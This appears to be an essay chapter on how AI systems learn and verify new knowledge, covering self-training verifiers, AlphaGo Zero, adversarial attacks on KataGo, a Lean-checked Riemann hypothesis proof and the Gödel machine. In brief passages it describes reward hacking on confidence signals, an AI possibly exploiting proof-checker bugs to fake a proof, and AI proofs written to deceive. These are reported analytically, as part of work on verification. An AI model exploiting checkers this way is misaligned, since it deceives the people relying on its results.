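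In Yi and colleagues' theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and answers only yes or no, accepting an example if it is close enough to that estimate. At first, this filtering removes random errors and the model improves. In the long run, however, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Making the verifier stricter or more lenient only changes how fast this happens. Yi and colleagues conclude that the early gains level off or even reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. In effect, the loop slowly transfers the verifier's knowledge into the model, which leaves open the question of how the verifier got that knowledge.

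### When the model is its own judge

A cheaper option is to have the model check its own answers. This can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a generation-verification gap, which is positive when the answer a verifier selects from several attempts is right more often than a single answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that check their own outputs, filter or reweight them, and then train on the result. They found that the gap largely determines how much such a model improves, and that one version of the gap grows steadily with the computation used in the model's original training.

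The simplest judge is a majority vote. The earlier model is right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If it answers 11 times independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time, so training on the majority answer would help. This is consistent with the earlier result that the best successor is a copy, because the vote replaces Q with a sharper target. The vote is calculated from answers the model could already give, so it adds no outside information. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 92% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse.

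*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that a vote among a model's answers was more accurate than a single attempt on three sets of test problems, so the voted answers give the model something to learn from. This advantage shrinks as training makes the model's answers more consistent. Once the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the vote is no more accurate than a single attempt, and further improvement has to come from other questions. Unanimous agreement also no longer indicates that an answer is correct.

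Later results are consistent with this. The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Chen, Wang and Qu, covers 1,250 papers and includes several loops in which a model improves without any outside check. Lee and Liang (2026) gave a model questions without answers and had it filter its own solutions by checking them. The model improved in mathematics, science and coding, with no tools and no stronger model to learn from. Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's programming just by training it on its own samples after cutting out unlikely continuations. Cutting these out also sharpens the target.

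Other loops stop producing much new information. DeVilling's *The Mirror Loop* (2025) had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the run, as the models increasingly reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. The experiment did not retrain the models, but such revisions would contain little new information to train on.

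The worst results come from rewarding a model for being confident or consistent. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that such rewards are systematically too high for confident mistakes, so training strengthens the errors the model is least likely to correct. Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in models that answer questions about pictures. Rewarding consistent answers can teach a model to rely on what is usually true and pay too little attention to the picture.

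### Running the answers as code

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, also has a model invent and solve its own problems, without any human-written tasks, but here a computer runs the code to check the answers. For example, if the model writes a short program and predicts its output, running the program settles whether the prediction is right, regardless of the model's confidence. The model proposes both the task and the answer, but the check relies on a programming language that people designed. Passing the check proves that the prediction is right for that program and input, but not that the task was worth doing. The system also began with a model already trained on a large body of data. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, self-play of this kind works remarkably well where a program can do the checking.

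An outside check does not guarantee steady progress, though. Lin (2026) trained models to write code and rewarded them only when the code worked. The success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero, and standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse. Even a check that reliably rejects bad programs can't ensure that the training method makes good use of the result. Pu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that self-play depends on both an outside basis for the reward and control over which examples enter the training set, and that it normally collapses if either fails.

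Nobody knows the minimum rate of outside signal needed to keep such a loop improving. Chen, Wang and Qu list this first among the field's open problems and call it the "exchange rate of grounding". The condition on aₜ does not give this rate, because it represents every outside contribution as a share of perfect data. A page of human text, a yes or no from a verifier and the output of a program carry different amounts of information, and how much a model gains from each depends on what it can already do.

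## Go programs that learn by playing themselves

A program can learn a board game with very little information from outside. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, which became far better at Go than any person by playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games. Each game ended in a win or a loss, which takes one bit to record, so the results of all 4.9 million games in its first training run would fit into about 0.6 megabytes.

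### How the programs learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a loop in which a neural network and a search procedure improve each other. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's settings start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. The loop then repeats five steps.

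1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations went to each option.
3. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner. The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brings v closer to z, and p closer to π, the share of simulations that each move received. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings.
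5. The new version plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

Within a simulation, the search always follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average forecast for the positions already reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves the network gave the highest probabilities, but it can switch to others. Suppose early in a game the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. If the positions that follow A get poor forecasts, A's average falls and the search tries B more often. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, the network learns to give B a probability of 75% in that position.

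The network learns from the search's choices, which are much better than its own, so it does not simply copy itself as a language model does when it trains on its own unfiltered text. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

The search alone could not have corrected the network, because it relies on the network's forecasts. The final score is the independent check. To save computing time, however, the program resigned games that it judged lost, so its own forecast decided those results. To guard against mistakes, Silver and colleagues had it play 10% of the games to the end regardless of the forecast, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would have given up a winnable game.

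People supplied the rules, the scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important. They also designed the network and the learning method, but they supplied no examples of good play. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

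After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that it trained for nine hours on chess, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

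### What people learned from them

People already knew much of what the programs discovered. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many human chess concepts in the network of a program that had never seen a human game. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences in Go, but it eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

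Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such new knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people. They took positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move, and compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, a vector w, such that

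w·z⁺ ≥ w·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Each such vector is a candidate concept. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to play similar positions better, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They removed another 27% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

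Four of the world's leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Individually, they went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later.

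This is modest evidence. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched what AlphaZero would have played.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences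 earlier in the game.

Memorisation does not seem to explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although almost every game is new by move 21. A natural experiment gives better evidence that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean players who had no access to AI while serving in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

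In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found a much smaller effect on how games begin. In 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, the mix of first and second moves changed abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. No new families of openings appeared. The two findings are compatible because players can begin in the usual way and still play better afterwards. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports a lasting change of that sort. It found that professionals, like the programs, now sustain positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on each other.

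Shin and colleagues' measure has a weakness, however. It counts a move as good if KataGo does, and KataGo can be badly wrong.

### How to beat a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo. It won most of its games by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. KataGo's self-play had rarely explored such positions, and KataGo did not detect the threat. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

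So much search may have failed to help because the network made similar errors in many positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an early AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, explains that averaging over many positions tends to cancel out the network's errors. This works if some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges nearly every position containing a threatened ring in the same direction, averaging preserves the error. A search that reached the capture itself would expose the mistake, but the search may explore other moves instead.

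KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. A retrained ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. The developer then added positions from this attack and another one, but a further ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. The original attack had won more often, so the extra training probably made KataGo harder to exploit. However, KataGo still could not handle ring positions in general, although people find them easy.

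### Verified games and an unverified policy

KataGo had the exact rules of Go throughout. The rules determine whether a program won a particular game, but the claim that its policy (its way of choosing moves) is strong everywhere covers every position an opponent could bring about. Even the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer run are a tiny sample of these positions. Beheim puts the number of possible ways to play the first seven moves at 94 quadrillion, more than three billion for each game in that run.

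The sample is also biased, because the program's own choices determine which positions it meets. Suppose that a type of position it misplays comes up in one self-play game in 100 million. The chance that 29 million games include no example is

(1 − 10⁻⁸)²⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 75%.

An opponent who can force this position in half of all games could then win half of them, however well the program plays other positions. Self-play provides an opponent that plays to win, but this opponent is a copy of the program with the same undetected weakness, so it can't deliberately exploit it.

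People can verify a policy completely if the problem is small enough. For example, programmers compute chess endgame tablebases by working backwards through every possible position with up to seven pieces, and the tablebases give a perfect move for each one. Nobody can do this for a full game of Go.

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by running a different opponent program against it under the same rules. Each win was a verified counterexample to the claim that KataGo was strong everywhere. The attacks therefore do not support the view that a computer needs contact with the physical world to discover its mistakes.

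### Where this method can work

AlphaGo Zero's method needs a simulator that gives the exact consequences of every move and can be run a very large number of times. The first training run played 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. At one physical experiment per second, the same number of trials would take about 50,000 years. Silver and colleagues say the method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position.

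Some parts of science and engineering, like Go, have exact rules that a computer can apply quickly. A computer can execute a program, simulate a digital circuit's logic or check a formal proof. It can also calculate the orbits of planets very accurately from known equations, although those equations originally came from observation. Chemistry is harder because the computation needed to solve the equations for a molecule's electrons exactly generally grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations and have to check them against measurements. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a living cell, an ageing body or an economy. A program could still practise in a rough simulation of a cell, but it might learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

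Self-play also provides an evenly matched opponent, which exact rules alone do not. Such an opponent makes each result as informative as possible, about one bit per game. A theorem-proving program has no such opponent. If it attempts a theorem that it can prove only once in a thousand tries, each result provides about 0.01 bits on average, so someone or something has to find problems of suitable difficulty.

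## Proofs and calculations: the Riemann hypothesis and theoretical physics

In 2026, people working with AI settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades or longer, including the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs are the best evidence so far that automated research can establish something new without an experiment. Theoretical physicists are also getting new calculations from AI, but their checks are looser, and a correct calculation does not show whether the theory behind it is true.

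### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. It represents a mathematical statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof of that statement as an object of that type. A computer can therefore check a proof mechanically by checking that the object has the right type.

Let P and Q be any two statements. The following Lean code proves that if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P":

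```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. The second is the proof term, a function that turns any proof h of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P". Lean checks it as follows.

1. By assumption, h proves P ∧ Q.
2. Its right half, h.right, therefore proves Q, and its left half, h.left, proves P.
3. Pairing them in that order gives a proof of Q ∧ P.
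4. The whole function therefore has the type P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, which matches the statement.

If the author had written the two halves in their original order, the pair would have had the type P ∧ Q, and Lean would have rejected it.

Proof terms for serious theorems are enormous, so people and AI systems usually write higher-level commands that generate them. A small program, the kernel, then checks the finished term. If a mistake by the AI or in one of the commands produces a bad term, the kernel will reject it, so someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whatever wrote the proof.

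Every proof also relies on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third lets them choose an element from any non-empty collection. Someone could cheat by adding the desired theorem as a fourth axiom, or by leaving a gap in the proof with Lean's placeholder, "sorry". Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and either trick would show up in that list.

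### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for any complex number s with a real part above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x log x. Computers had confirmed the conjecture for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of such checking could settle it.

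In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had found a new partial result about the zeros. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the company and one of the two mathematicians who examined that result, released a full proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work, which begins on October 6 with a related argument that OpenAI had announced and ends on November 16.

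Alpöge supplied the strategy. Stepanov's proof of an analogous hypothesis about function fields, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers, uses functions that vanish several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one mathematical setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The research was only partly automated, though Claude seems to have done much of the work that a human collaborator would once have done.

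Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written by hand. Reading it at a line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. There was good reason to be suspicious. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and that almost all of them are wrong.

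The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library, maintained by volunteers.) The communities confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several proof checkers accepted the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code independently.

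Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the release, which contains five theorems. One is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted every one, and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, written by other programmers, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems rely on.

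Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the exported proof on 64 processor threads.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

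The kernels established that the hypothesis is true but did not explain why. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for human readers with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Hundreds of papers had derived results by assuming the hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians also hoped that a proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere, but Williams reported four days after the release that it was too early to tell whether this one does.

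### Whether the checkers could be wrong

Like any program, a kernel can have bugs. A soundness bug is dangerous because it could let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. In August 2026 Lean's developers dealt with several soundness bugs after AI systems became very good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls the worry that an AI might find it easier to exploit such a bug than to write the proof. He had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

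Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. They also built a kernel, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its reliability. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows that set theory contains a model of everything con-leche accepts. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's rules therefore cannot allow a proof of a contradiction. A fault in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into machine instructions, could still cause an error, so the developers translated con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler.

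Claude wrote con-leche and its proof of consistency under Breitner's close supervision, so con-leche's check of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis might not count as independent. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and both the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof of the hypothesis. For an invalid proof to be accepted, several programs written by different people in different programming languages would all have to fail on it. Few other results in science have been checked this independently of whoever proposed them.

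### What the formal statement means

All of these programs check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but they cannot confirm that the statement correctly expresses the intended mathematical claim. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction and recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly written to deceive.

A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

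That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone mistakenly defined the zeta function so that it never equalled zero. Then "every other zero has real part 1/2" would be true because there were no zeros, and every kernel would accept a proof of a few lines.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read. It says that for every complex number s, if

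- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that sequence, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

The last condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. If that value had been zero, a statement that did not exclude 1 would have been trivially false. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which describes the project behind the formal statement, discusses this problem.

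The formal statement depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted both. The 2025 project had also used its definitions to prove known results, such as Dirichlet's theorem that there are infinitely many primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15. A badly wrong definition would probably have made these proofs fail. Because the statement was public before Alpöge and Claude found their proof, they could not have adjusted it to fit the proof.

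The checkers also had to make sure that the proof was of the intended statement. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs then compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and the statements matched exactly. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition.

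Other theorems are harder to check in this way. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the formal statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

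Sometimes the formal code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Formal checking is still worthwhile because it catches slips like the sign error that led to the retraction of three papers in the release that had no Lean code.

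### A counterexample that is quick to check

Disproving a conjecture can take much less machinery. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture, as Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first one.

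The map F(x, y) = (x + y², y) is an easy case. Its determinant is

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

at every point. The map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it, as the conjecture predicts.

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find a map for which the prediction fails. Mathematicians already knew that any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, because a map with a constant, non-zero determinant that never does so has a polynomial inverse. To verify a counterexample, a person or a computer algebra program multiplies out the determinant, checks that everything except a constant cancels, and then substitutes the two points. The conjecture is false in three dimensions, and also in every higher dimension, because the example still works after adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

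Tao observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The problem resembles the file search, in which a program looks for one marked position, except that here there are infinitely many places to look. Nobody needs to trust the AI, Lean or another mathematician to verify the counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis could not have been verified so quickly, because it makes a claim about infinitely many zeros and no single example can prove it.

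### A new formula for gluons

Physicists have also used AI to derive new consequences of existing theories. One example concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force between quarks. For each possible outcome of a collision, physicists calculate an amplitude, a number whose squared size determines how probable that outcome is. A gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its motion. Textbooks said that at tree level, the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if there are more than three gluons and only one has negative helicity.

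*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) goes through the usual argument that the amplitude is zero. The formula for the amplitude includes a factor of p², where p is the momentum of one of the gluons, and p² is zero for any massless particle. The amplitude is therefore zero as long as the rest of the formula stays finite. But when the momenta line up in a special way, called half-collinear, the rest of the formula can become infinite, and its product with p² need not be zero.

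In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026), physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand before turning to AI, and the expressions grew rapidly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them for one region of the possible momenta, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved it. The physicists checked by hand that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds the amplitude for a given number of gluons from the amplitudes for smaller numbers. They also confirmed that it meets several known conditions, such as the rule for what happens as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

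*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), a follow-up about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, shows how much simpler such formulas can become. For five gravitons, the general expression has 44 terms. In one special region it reduces to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43],

where each bracket is a number that depends on the momenta of two of the particles.

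A pattern in the first few cases is not enough to establish a formula. For example, suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line. With one, two, three, four and five points, the disc is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. Six points give at most 31 pieces, not the 32 that the pattern suggests. The gluon formula needed a proof for the same reason. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of test problems for AI in theoretical physics, applies this principle to grading, on the grounds that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid.

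Physicists checked the gluon formula independently of the models that proposed and proved it. This is how theoretical physics normally works, but it relies on physicists doing the algebra correctly, so it is less reliable than checking a proof with six kernels.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

One new formula might be a lucky success. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gives a better idea of how reliable AI is at such work. It tests AI agents on 50 well-defined, research-level calculations with unpublished solutions, so a model could not have memorised them. The agents could use the tools a physicist would have, and a program graded only their final answers.

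OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers were initially marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but closer inspection found the errors in the human solutions.

Most of these answers had not been public before, but the people who set the problems already knew them. The corrections were new even to the problem setters. They show that the official solutions were a fallible check and that comparing two separate derivations can expose a mistake in either one.

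If two derivations produce the same long formula, both are probably right, because different mistakes would rarely lead to the same result. Agreement is weaker evidence if both derivations rest on the same false assumption. A grader who trusted the textbooks would have marked a non-zero amplitude in the half-collinear case as wrong.

### What a correct calculation says about nature

All of these physics results have the form "if the theory is true, then this follows". A proof or a careful calculation can verify the conditional. A physicist also needs evidence that the theory is true before concluding that nature behaves as the calculation describes.

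A deduction can be correct even when the theory it starts from is false. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that united three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists worked out that, if the theory was true, protons should decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years. This is far longer than the age of the universe, but a large tank of water contains so many protons that a few should decay each year. In the 1980s experimenters watched thousands of tonnes of water and did not see the predicted decays, which showed that the theory in its original form was false, although the physicists had deduced its consequences correctly.

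The theory of gluons is in a much better position, because decades of collider measurements support it. A new prediction about ordinary collisions would inherit some of that support before anyone tested it. An AI could therefore learn something about the physical world by calculation alone, as long as earlier experimenters had tested the theory under similar conditions. (Choosing between rival theories is a harder problem.)

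The new gluon formula doesn't benefit from this. The half-collinear gluons it requires can exist only if their momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time and two of space. No collider could produce them, so for now the formula is knowledge about a theory.

### Whether mathematics counts as new knowledge

Someone who accepts Kelly's objection could reply that it was never about the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly wrote about ageing cells, fusion and subatomic particles, and nobody can learn how a cell ages from a theorem. On this view, mathematics is not knowledge of the world, so success in mathematics is no evidence that an AI can learn about the world by thinking.

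The reply is fair to Kelly, but accepting it means abandoning the general objection, because in mathematics a system cut off from the world can find out which of its new ideas are true. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it without an experiment. The checks relied on logic and on software and definitions that people had written. The remaining objection is narrower and concerns claims that only new observations can test.

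The narrower objection still applies to most of biology and medicine. How much it limits AI depends partly on whether skill at proving theorems carries over to other work. Williams suggests that it may not carry far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. These views are closer than they sound, because a wedding plan can't be formally checked the way a proof can.

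The line between mathematics and practical knowledge is also blurred, because some theorems are about algorithms that people use. The generalized Riemann hypothesis provides an example. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and a common way to test a number n is to do a calculation with n and some smaller number, the base. Every prime passes, whatever the base, but a composite number fails for most bases. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that, if the generalized hypothesis is true, some fairly small base will expose every composite. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to try the bases up to

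2(ln n)².

For a 300-digit number, this means about 950,000 bases. Alpöge and Claude's proof therefore makes Miller's test certain to give the right answer. But the practical gain is modest. Programmers usually try a few dozen random bases, each of which misses a composite at most a quarter of the time, so after 40 tries the chance of a mistake is below one in 10²⁴. A slower method that needs no unproved hypothesis has also existed since 2002.

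Other theorems have more direct uses. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reports that verified privacy software at Amazon uses a result about theta functions that the project needed for its work on the zeta function. In a May 2026 talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura described how a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression setting, returns exactly the original. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 bytes alone.

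The theorem is about the Lean translation, so it does not rule out a bug in the original program. It also does not guarantee that a particular computer will run the code correctly, since a faulty memory chip could still corrupt the file. The assumption that the hardware works is based on engineers' tests. Under that assumption, an AI can prove something new about a program in a data centre, and people outside can rely on it.

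## Programs that rewrite themselves

An AI that can prove a theorem about a file-compression program might also prove one about its own code. If it could prove that a change would make it better, it could improve itself without first testing the new version. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for such a program, but nobody has built a useful one, and existing self-rewriting programs rely on tests.

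### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's program, the Gödel machine, has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the environment, for example by steering a robot. The other, the proof searcher, looks for new code to replace any part of the program, including the searcher itself, and for a proof that the switch is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formal statements that refer to themselves.

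"Worthwhile" means raising the utility u, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect from the present time t to the end of its life T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

The right-hand side includes every alternative the searcher might find later, so a switch that passes is better than both keeping the present code and waiting for another switch.

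Such a proof needs axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards, the resources each action uses and how the environment responds. The axioms about the environment can be vague, for example that it follows some unknown program and that programs that take long to run are less likely. But if they are false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful change. The result is conditional on the axioms, just as a calculation in theoretical physics is conditional on its assumptions. Schmidhuber also has to assume that the axioms are consistent, because anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms.

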